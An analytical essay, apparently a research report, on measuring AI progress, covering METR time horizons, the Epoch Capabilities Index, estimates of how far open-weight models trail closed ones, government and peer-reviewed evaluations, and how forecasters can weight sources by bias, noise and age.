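*I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at METR's doubling rate. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, METR's Joel Becker described the staff as "increasingly nervous about the measurements". Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

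### Can the trend be trusted?

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that more than one growth curve fits the data. METR replies that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But that comparison covers only models up to March 2025, and a mild acceleration would be hard to detect.

A forecast that quotes only a doubling time assumes that it stays constant, and this assumption can greatly change the result. From a time horizon of 12 hours, a constant doubling time of 4.3 months leads to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in about 32 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about 23 months.

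Another objection in the reanalysis is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. Allowing for the variation lowers the horizons, because hard tasks lower them more than easy ones raise them. The 80% horizons fall the most, by about a factor of ten according to the post's full title. Forecasts change less, because the correction shifts the whole line down without changing its slope. By the post's estimate, this delays any given milestone by about a year at most.

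A different complaint is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and vague goals. METR largely agrees. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when a grader considers the work as a whole. It also notes that its contractors lack a regular employee's background knowledge, so its "two-hour" tasks are closer to what a new hire could do in two hours.

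Evidence from other tasks supports METR's doubling time much better than its estimates of individual models' horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) applied a similar method to different machine-learning problems and found a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. But it gave GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, more than six times METR's figure. The claim that horizons double every four or five months therefore has some support beyond METR's own tasks, at least for programming, but the claim that AI can now do 12-hour tasks depends on which tasks are used.

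### Putting tests from different years on one scale

Most benchmarks have no human times, and few stay useful for long enough to show a trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method that education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, along with a slope α that describes how quickly the benchmark goes from hard to easy. In the basic form of the model, the expected score is

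score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A Bayesian fit then searches for the values that best explain all the scores together. The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. An ECI score therefore can't meaningfully double any more than an Elo score can.

Models that took several tests link the years together. In this simple example, α is 0.1 for both tests:

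| | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | Not tested | 73% |

If A's capability is 100, the older test's difficulty must also be 100. B's 88% on that test puts B's capability 20 points higher, at 120. B's 27% on the newer test puts that test's difficulty 10 points above B's capability, at 130. C's 73% on the newer test then puts C's capability at 140. The fit places C 40 points above A, though they never took the same test.

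That chain depends on B. If B had scored 95% on the older test, perhaps because some answers had leaked, it would have been rated about 129 instead of 120. The newer test would then seem nine points harder, and C and every later model that took only that test would rise by nine points. The trend would steepen even though the later models' answers hadn't changed.

Thin overlap is riskiest when the linking model scores near a test's ceiling. In the formula, a small gain in capability raises a score of 95% only about a fifth as much as a score of 50%, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in estimated capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* makes the broader point that a test whose questions are all about equally hard can measure only a narrow range of ability. More linking models help if their errors are independent, and sixteen models in B's position would cut the error to a quarter.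 In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a staff member wrote that the group prioritizes frontier models and that coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". The smaller models' places on the scale are therefore probably less certain.

More links can't correct for a change in what the tests measure. If the older tests are mostly exam questions and the newer ones mostly programming, models that are unusually good at exams will make the newer tests look harder than they are. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilt the index with more benchmarks, excluding eight benchmarks that people find easy, and got different values.

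Globaia, a website that charts the index, warns that Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in early September 2026 but 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anyone drawing a trend should therefore take all the scores from the same day's table.

The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks steady or explosive. METR's time horizons curve sharply upwards on a linear axis, while the ECI rises more nearly in a straight line. On a logarithmic axis, the horizons also form a roughly straight line. The two charts may well describe the same progress, and neither shape is evidence by itself that AI is or isn't accelerating.

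### Joining versions of an index

Without links of this kind, a trend can point the wrong way. A chart that joined the Intelligence Index's tables from early June and late October 2026 would show Claude Opus 5.5, with 58 points, below the older Claude Opus 4.8, with 61, only because the tests had changed.

Subtracting a constant does not reliably correct for a revision, because the same revision could lower one model's score by two points and another's by eight. Some totals for older models may also be estimates. If Artificial Analysis shows an estimated total while its own evaluation is pending, Raschka copies that estimate into the gallery.

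Globaia switched from the Intelligence Index to the ECI in November because version 5 of the index covered only the newest models. Artificial Analysis also uses item response theory for its Progress Index, so that models released years apart can share a scale. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* instead divides the history into eras, each with its own tests, and sets the best result in each era to 100. This is a fair way to compare rivals within an era, but it can't show how much the best models improved from one era to the next, because every era's best result is 100.

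### How far open-weight models are behind

The gap between open-weight and closed models is a good test of these methods, because at least six estimates from the past 14 months range from three to eight months. Three of them come from Epoch AI. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson, 2025) and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used the ECI, while *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a version of it for cybersecurity.

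Two are from governments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The most recent, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses the Progress Index.

| Source | Date | Tests | Open-weight models | Lag |
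|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson | October 2025 | General (ECI) | Average of the leaders | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General (ECI) | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity (Cyber ECI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
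| Raschka | December 2026 | General (Progress Index) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before December 3. But when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, the lag was only 64 days. Neither model changed in between, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

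Averaging the lag over time can give twice the figure that measuring it at release does. If open developers release a model every 120 days and are always 60 days behind at release, their lag grows from 60 to 180 days before the next release and averages 120. An analyst could correctly report that they are two months behind or four months behind, depending on the method.

A model's lag in months also isn't proportional to its gap in points. On December 3 the closed leader had 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap that corresponded to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 14 points behind Kimi at 323, but closed models had first reached Ergo's level 84 days before they reached Kimi's. When the frontier moves quickly, an open-weight model can fall further behind in points while its lag in months stays the same or shrinks.

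### Why two estimates from May differ by four months

One of the estimates from CAISI and Epoch AI is twice the other, and the choice of tests probably explains much of the gap. Both estimates came out in the same month, so the date can't explain it. CAISI found that on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which it had chosen before seeing the results, the model was similar to GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

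A test can hide a gap between two models when both score near the maximum. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three points on two of CAISI's three mathematics tests and tied it on the third, because both models scored at least 96% on all three. It trailed by 33 to 39 points on an abstract-reasoning test, a private programming test and a set of hacking challenges. Someone comparing the models mainly on mathematics would have concluded that the gap had almost closed.

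CAISI combined the tests using a simpler version of Epoch AI's formula that has no slope and treats each task separately. The resulting scores were 1,260 points for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

*How far behind are open models?* found a similar split across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones. As with version 5 of the Intelligence Index, the difference could come from training on public questions or from which skills the benchmarks test, so it matters which kind of test an estimate used. CAISI's figure also covers a single Chinese model, whereas Epoch AI averaged over the leading open-weight models.

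### Cybersecurity and general ability

Raschka's three-month lag differs from Lee and Barry's six to seven months for more than one reason. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public in mid-October, so the best open-weight model in Lee and Barry's comparison was Zhipu's GLM-5.3. A stronger model would have shortened the lag on almost any test.

A later British test used the same model as Raschka, which helps to isolate the effect of the tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated networks. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, so Kimi was four to five months behind when its weights came out, compared with about two months on the Progress Index. Open-weight models thus seem to lag further in hacking than in general ability, though three networks are a small sample.

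The type of hacking task matters too. In July, AISI had found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on 70 short tasks that each tested a specific skill. On longer attacks, which a model had to plan and carry out alone, it matched only a model from the previous November. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI regards the result on longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of those tasks. Choosing one end of AISI's range requires deciding which type of task matters more.

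Like cybersecurity, furniture assembly has a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test where models have to reason about photos of half-built IKEA products.

### The effect of plotting only record holders

Charts of the "frontier" usually show only the best score so far, so the line never falls, and lucky results can raise it as well as real improvements. Suppose ten closed models are equally capable and each score has a random error of two ECI points. The highest score will be about three points too high on average. If there are only two open-weight models, the higher of their scores will be about one point too high. The larger number of closed models alone therefore adds about two points to the gap, or about a month if the frontier is rising by two points a month.

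Charts of record scores also ignore cost. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots each model's Progress Index score at its highest-scoring effort setting, and Epoch AI takes a model's best result on each benchmark. The trend shows what the best models can do with a generous budget, and progress at a fixed price could be faster or slower.

### Extending the lag into the future

Mozilla, which favours open models, used METR's data in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) to estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months. That lag means closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The conversion assumes that closed models' time horizons, the length of task they can handle, double every 5.5 months. With METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, the same ratio would be a lag of 3.4 months.

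Mozilla also found that open-weight models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But such forecasts are fragile. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index to zero. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin had also found a roughly constant lag of about five months across 18 separate tests, and this turned out to be the better prediction.

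### From Arena's votes to the Stanford AI Index

Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that the same gap, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, shrank from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. These widely repeated figures are ratios of Elo scores from Arena, so they are as meaningless as Scientific American's 12%.

The percentages make more sense as win rates. If the best open-weight model had about 1,150 points at the start and 1,360 at the end, the closed leader's advantage fell from about 92 points to 23. The formula then predicts that voters would have preferred the closed model in about 63% of comparisons at first and 53% a year later, so the gap did narrow, at least in voters' preferences.

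A win rate of 53% can also occur despite a large difference on difficult questions. Suppose 80% of prompts are so easy that both models answer well and voters choose roughly at random. If the closed model wins two thirds of the remaining comparisons, its overall win rate is only 53%. As models improve, more prompts become this easy, so the gap on Arena can shrink even if the gap on hard problems does not.

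The end date, February 2025, also mattered. It fell just after the release of DeepSeek-R1, then the strongest open-weight model, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around that time. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek-R1 was still 130 days behind the closed frontier on the day its weights came out.

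## How peer-reviewed and government evaluations compare

Conference referees and government agencies don't sell evaluations to AI companies, which is a good reason to trust them more than a commercial leaderboard. But referees judge a paper mostly by reading it, and governments decide how much of their testing the public sees.

### What referees check

Most AI research goes through conferences rather than journals. A few referees check whether each paper's design can answer its question, whether the statistics support the conclusions, and whether the authors admit the weaknesses. This can catch an overstated claim or a missing comparison, but referees seldom rerun the experiments or check the test questions one by one, and they wouldn't have time to. Scale AI's engineers took 404 hours to review SWE-Bench Pro, about 100 times as long as a referee who spends four hours on a paper. The original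 SWE-bench passed review at a leading conference before auditors found its faulty tasks.

Referees also can't easily settle facts outside the paper. Singh and colleagues presented their audit of Arena at a conference in December 2025. The abstract still calls private testing "undisclosed", although Arena had replied months earlier that its policy was public.

### What got through review

*Measuring what Matters* gives the best picture of peer-reviewed benchmarks. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for language-model benchmarks cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini discarded those that seemed off topic, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts checked these by hand, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

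Only 16% of the 445 reviewed articles used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Arena publishes error margins for every score, so it does better on this point than the other 84%.

About 78% of the articles defined the ability they tested, but the experts judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the articles had a widely agreed definition. 42.6% of the articles reused material from older benchmarks, which makes it more likely that models had seen the answers. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

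Some of these figures are less reliable than others, because experts are more likely to disagree about whether a definition is "contested" than about whether an article includes a statistical test. Usually one expert assessed each article. When two experts independently assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time.

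The larger limitation is that the review covers only accepted papers, so it can't show whether they are better than rejected papers or commercial benchmarks.

### A thesis a referee might have sent back

Ryan Kearns, who co-wrote that review, also tried to measure construct validity with statistics. His master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, posted in February 2026, uses data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran downloadable models through the same public software until March 2025. The thesis covers 4,395 models and 19 groups of multiple-choice tasks, such as spotting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects.

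Kearns used factor analysis, a method psychologists use to find a few hidden abilities that could explain many test scores. With a standard version, Kearns found one dominant factor behind 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. The factor rose with the number of parameters in a model, and Kearns concluded that, although it looks like general intelligence, it was mostly a stand-in for size. In a new version that included size and let scores follow an S-shaped curve, three factors replaced the dominant one, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%.

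A version with the S-shaped curve and no size term gave almost the same three shares, 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, although the thesis credits the size term. This makes the thesis weaker evidence than it claims that "general ability" is really size.

Kearns also tested whether the new method makes better predictions than an existing one. Kearns hid one group of tasks at a time and used each method to predict how the highest-scoring fifth of models would do on it. The new method's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the improvement came from a single group of tasks. The significance test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated samples, although both methods predicted the same 19 groups. A paired test on the published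 numbers gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

The abstract nevertheless claims "higher predictive accuracy". A good referee would probably have objected to that claim and to the explanation of the three factors, because both problems are visible in the thesis itself. Peer review is good at catching this kind of error.

### How long review takes

Research on AI models often describes systems that their makers have already replaced:

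| Work | Newest data | First public version | Conference | Replaced by the last date shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | January 2024 | March 2024 | July 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, by GPT-4o |
| Singh and colleagues | April 2025 | April 2025 | December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, by Gemini 3 Pro |
| *Measuring what Matters* | Articles from 2024 | November 2025 | December 2025 | GPT-4o mini, by GPT-5 mini |
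| *Quantifying construct validity* | March 2025 | February 2026 | None | Llama 3, by Llama 4 |

Commercial testers are far quicker. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported its standing on the Intelligence Index the next day. Governments fall in between. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the earlier Kimi K3 about a week after its release, while CAISI took 31 days to publish its results for GLM-5.2.

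The delay matters more for measuring what AI can do than for finding flaws in a voting system. METR estimates that the length of task AI agents can handle doubles every 4.3 months. At that rate, it roughly triples in the seven months between Singh and colleagues' preprint and the conference, so a reviewed paper is a poor guide to what the best models can do now. A flaw in a voting system doesn't go out of date so quickly, and readers can learn about it from the preprint. Arena introduced its "preliminary" tag three months before the conference.

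### What government testers can do

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that included unreleased models. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used such access to test American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. This measures ability better, but it doesn't describe what customers get, because the public versions block some of the requests used in the tests.

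CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so the model's developer, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), never received the questions. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced two of the developer's published scores. It also used PortBench, its own private test of how well models rewrite programs in another programming language.

CAISI's error margins also include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which repeat runs don't measure. For example, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 hacking challenges, and the reported margin of 2.9 percentage points equals the standard error for a random sample of that size.

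Readers can use standard errors to judge whether a gap between scores could be chance. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, with standard errors of 4.5 and 4.0 points. The combined standard error is about 6 points, so the 19-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. On FrontierScience, a science test, Claude Opus 4.8 led by five points with a combined standard error of 4.2, so that lead could easily be chance.

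Government tests still have many of the weaknesses of commercial ones. CAISI was using SWE-bench Verified in July 2026, five months after OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark. On the three mathematics tests, the five models in the main comparison all scored between 95% and 100%. A prompt that Z.ai supplied changed scores on these tests by 5–10%, more than the whole spread between the models.

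The tests behind CAISI's overall measure also change. In May, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by eight months. In July, it found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. But between the two assessments, CAISI dropped the abstract-reasoning test, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly, and added a new hacking test, so some of the apparent catching up could come from the change of tests.

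### What governments choose to publish

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald. Its parent agency, NIST, lists only a handful of published model evaluations since 2025, all of Chinese models. American models appear in these reports only for comparison. As far as outsiders can tell, evaluations are selected for publication by the developer's nationality rather than by their results, but the public still learns much more about the faults of Chinese models than of American ones.

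The American government has an interest in showing that its companies are ahead. In 2025 CAISI announced its first DeepSeek results under a headline about "Shortcomings and Risks", and reported that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Its later reports were more mixed, which suggests that the agency wasn't only trying to make Chinese models look bad. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that publicly known hijacking attacks never worked against GLM-5.2.

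There is more evidence of political control over what CAISI publishes than of bias in its scores. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, so any pause was short, at least for reports on Chinese models.

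In August, a Democratic congressman, Khanna (2026), complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship and had lost two leaders since April. The GLM-5.2 assessment does lack a section on censorship, which the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation covered. Also in August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details of a new federal framework for evaluating advanced models.

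Even a published result can be hard to check. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Shen reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the assessment did not name. Without the names, readers cannot look up the models' release dates to convert the 44-point gap into months, and other laboratories cannot repeat the comparison.

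Britain's AISI probably has different incentives from CAISI. A large gap supports the US government's claims of American leadership, but a small one makes AISI's work look more urgent, because AISI warns that open-weight models can't be recalled after release. Yet the two institutes largely agreed on GLM-5.2. CAISI found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI found the same on its short tasks. This agreement is mildly reassuring, though the institutes work together and CAISI runs many of its tests in Inspect, which AISI developed.

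### One model, two verdicts

Kimi K3.1 Pro was evaluated on both a commercial index and a government test, which allows a direct comparison. In October, Franzen reported that it had overtaken GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, on the Intelligence Index. But on the simulated networks that AISI used, it only matched Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, and neither model completed the hardest network.

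These results don't contradict each other, because the index has no test devoted to hacking and AISI tested only hacking. A model can be excellent at office work and ordinary programming but mediocre at breaking into networks.

Version 5 of the index put Kimi K3.1 Pro about 12 points behind the leader and brought the two verdicts closer together.

### When rankings agree

When two rankings agree, how much they confirm each other depends on which models they cover and whether they share tests.

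Leaderboards agree more easily when the models they rank differ widely in ability. Suppose two leaderboards rank the same 20 models, and both put the ten strong ones above the ten weak ones but order each group at random. Their rank correlation will average 0.75 (1 would be perfect agreement), although neither contains any information about which of the top ten is best.

In Kearns's thesis, the average rank correlation between groups of tasks was 0.64, and individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Model size could produce some of this agreement by itself, because the models range from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters. The average fell to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for size. The remaining correlation may partly reflect the shared format, since every task was multiple-choice and ran on the same software.

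Shared tests have a similar effect. If two indices each average eight equally variable tests and have four in common, their scores will correlate at 0.5 even if the tests are otherwise unrelated. In practice the overlap is considerable. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was in both CAISI's July suite and the Intelligence Index at the time, and Epoch AI also runs SWE-bench Verified. Similarly, ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with Arena is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks, because ArenaHard's prompts come from Arena's users.

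A private test gives a cleaner comparison. These are five models' scores in the GLM-5.2 assessment, with each public test's rank correlation with PortBench in the last row:

| Model | PortBench (private, programming) | SWE-bench Verified (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) | SMT 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 80.1% | 89.6% | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
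| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7% | 87.1% | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.8% | 73.6% | 90.4% | 95.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 97.8% |
| Correlation with PortBench | | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The two programming tests agree most closely, as expected if both measure programming ability. In mathematics, all five models score near the maximum, and Mythos Preview's score alone has a standard error of 3.5 points, nearly as large as the gap between first and last place. The negative correlation for mathematics therefore doesn't show that models that are better at programming are worse at mathematics.

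With only five models, even the 0.8 is weak evidence, because the rankings from two unrelated tests would match at least that well about one time in 15. The public programming test also makes the Chinese models look much closer. GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 14 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 38 on PortBench, so two tests can rank models similarly and still show very different gaps between them.

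## How forecasters should weight the sources

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from three to eight months. Relying on one source wastes the information in the others, while a plain average gives a year-old estimate as much weight as last week's. The standard statistical approach does better by giving less weight to sources that are likely to be further off, and it needs only a rough guess at how wrong each source could be.

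### Bias, noise and age

The method starts by splitting each published number into three parts:

reported value = truth + bias + noise

Noise is the part of a source's error that would change if the source repeated its measurement, for example because different people voted. Bias is the part that would stay the same. A larger sample shrinks noise in proportion to 1/√n, because the errors of individual observations partly cancel, but it doesn't reduce bias, because every observation contains it.

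Suppose voters' taste for long answers adds 15 points to a model's Arena score. With 3,000 votes, sampling noise has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the typical total error is √(15² + 6.3²), or 16.3 points. With 300,000 votes, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, but the total error falls only 8%, to 15.0 points.

Sometimes a forecaster can estimate a bias and subtract it. When the Center for AI Safety reran three OpenAI models in OpenAI's own harness, it got scores 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points lower than OpenAI had announced. Subtracting two points from OpenAI's next announced score on a similar test would be a reasonable start, though three results are a small sample. If the direction of the bias is unknown, the forecaster can treat it as another random error.

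Results also age, because the truth may have moved since the measurement. If the changes from month to month are independent, their variances add up, so the uncertainty grows with the square root of the time elapsed. The total variance is then

variance = b² + s² + d² × t

where b is the likely size of the bias, s is the standard deviation of the noise, d is the typical change in one month, and t is the number of months since the measurement. The clock starts when the researchers collected their data, which for a peer-reviewed paper can be long before publication.

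Each source gets a weight of 1/variance, and the combined estimate is the weighted average. If the sources' errors are independent, no other set of weights gives a more precise average.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two current leaderboards put the lag of open-weight models at 3 and 6.5 months, each with a standard deviation of 2 months for bias and noise together. A peer-reviewed study with year-old data puts it at 8 months, with a standard deviation of 1.5 months. The true lag drifts over time, with a standard deviation of 1 month times the square root of the months elapsed, so the age of the study's data adds 12 to its variance.

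| Source | Lag in months | Variance | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard A | 3 | 4 | 0.2500 | 44% |
| Leaderboard B | 6.5 | 4 | 0.2500 | 44% |
| Study | 8 | 2.25 + 12 = 14.25 | 0.0702 | 12% |

(0.2500 × 3 + 0.2500 × 6.5 + 0.0702 × 8) / 0.5702 ≈ 5.15

The combined estimate is about 5.2 months. Its standard error is 1/√0.5702, or 1.3 months, so the 95% interval runs from about 2.6 to 7.7 months. The study was the most precise source when it was new, but it now has the least influence on the estimate.

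That depends on how fast the lag really drifts:

| Drift in one month | Study's share | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12% | 5.15 months |
| 0.5 months | 28% | 5.65 months |
| 0.25 months | 40% | 6.05 months |
| None | 47% | 6.28 months |

Forecasters can check their guesses against measurements. The six published estimates of the lag from the past 14 months have a standard deviation of about two months, so the figure for the leaderboards is realistic. Epoch AI's second general estimate was one month higher than its first, seven months earlier, which suggests a typical monthly drift of about 1/√7, or 0.4 months. Using that drift gives a combined estimate of 5.8 months. But the drift comes from only two estimates, and part of the rise may be noise.

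The drift term suits a quantity that could move either way. If a quantity grows steadily, the forecaster should adjust the old number for that growth before widening its margin of error. At METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, a time horizon of two hours a year ago corresponds to nearly 14 hours today.

### Sources that share their mistakes

The weights above assume that each source makes its own mistakes. If the errors of n equally precise sources have a correlation of r, together they are worth only

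n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent sources. Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1.7. When sources copy the same figure, r is 1 and any number of them count as one. BOND's slide, Stanford's AI Index and Arena's own leaderboard are one source in this sense.

If the two leaderboards in the worked example had a correlation of 0.6, they would count as 1.25 sources instead of two. The study's share would rise to 18% and the combined estimate to 5.3 months.

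The r in this formula is the correlation between the sources' errors, not their scores. Two excellent leaderboards will have highly correlated scores because both are close to the truth, and that is no reason to discount them. To measure r, a forecaster would need a record of how each source's past numbers compared with better ones that came later. Few forecasters have such a record, so they usually have to estimate r from what the sources share, such as test questions, a judge model or a press release.

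Leaderboards can also agree because everyone already knows roughly which models are strong. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to predict how AI systems will do on a benchmark that the entrants haven't seen. Before any system had answered a question, language models put 77% to 80% of pairs of systems in the right order. A forecaster therefore learns little from a new leaderboard that orders four fifths of pairs as expected. The pairs in an unexpected order are more informative, though some will be errors.

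### Yes-or-no claims

Some claims have no number to average, such as the claim that model A is better at programming than model B. For these a forecaster can use Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that model A is better than model B, or odds of one to one. An independent tester reports that A is better 80% of the time when it is, and 20% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio for that report is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. If the tester reports that A is better, the forecaster should multiply the odds by 4, which gives four to one, or 80%.

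Now suppose A's developer runs the same test once and would publish the result only if A won. A published win still has a ratio of 4, because the test is just as accurate. But if the forecaster knows the test took place and sees no published result, that is evidence against A. The ratio is then 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, and the chance that A is better falls to 20%.

The published win is weak evidence if the developer can keep running tests until the model wins one. With ten independent tests of this kind, a worse model has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of winning at least one, and a better model is almost certain to. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.12, so the win should move the forecaster only from 50% to 53%. If a source would have announced a win whatever happened, the ratio is exactly 1, and the announcement should not change the forecast, however detailed it is.

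It therefore matters a good deal how many benchmarks, model variants or definitions of market share a source tried before publishing. When an investor's survey names one of the investor's own companies as market leader, the likelihood ratio is probably somewhat above 1, because the investor could have picked a different measure but couldn't have produced any result it wanted.

The same rule gives extra weight to a company's admissions of faults in its own benchmark. Scale AI repaired or discarded 66% of the tasks in its SWE-Bench Pro. If a company would make such an admission 30% of the time when its benchmark had serious faults and 2% of the time when it didn't, the likelihood ratio in favor of serious faults is 15.

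### A checklist and what it misses

Librarians have a checklist for judging grey literature called AACODS, which stands for authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. According to Charles Sturt University's *Grey Literature*, Jessica Tyndall of the Flinders University medical library created it, and the checklist dates from 2010. Here it is applied to the Intelligence Index and to McKinsey's 2026 survey on AI in business:

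| Criterion | Intelligence Index | McKinsey survey |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Artificial Analysis, which runs the tests itself | A large, well-known consultancy |
| Accuracy | Public prompts, weights and grading rules, but private tasks or answers behind 60% of the index | Known sample size, but respondents estimate the effect on profit themselves |
| Coverage | Nine listed tests, none of them devoted to hacking | 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion |
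| Objectivity | Sells services to companies it ranks | Sells advice on using AI |
| Date | Version 5.0.1, November 2026 | May 4 to June 8, 2026 |
| Significance | Runs the same tests on many rival models | Asks about profit as well as use |

Both sources do fairly well on the checklist. The Intelligence Index does especially well on openness, since Artificial Analysis also lists 14 retired tests on its methodology page. Yet McKinsey's adoption rate of nearly 90% is more than four times the US Census Bureau's, and a reader who applied the checklist could still mistake it for the rate among all businesses. The coverage question is whether a source states its limits, and a source can do that clearly even if its sample is wrong for the reader's purpose.

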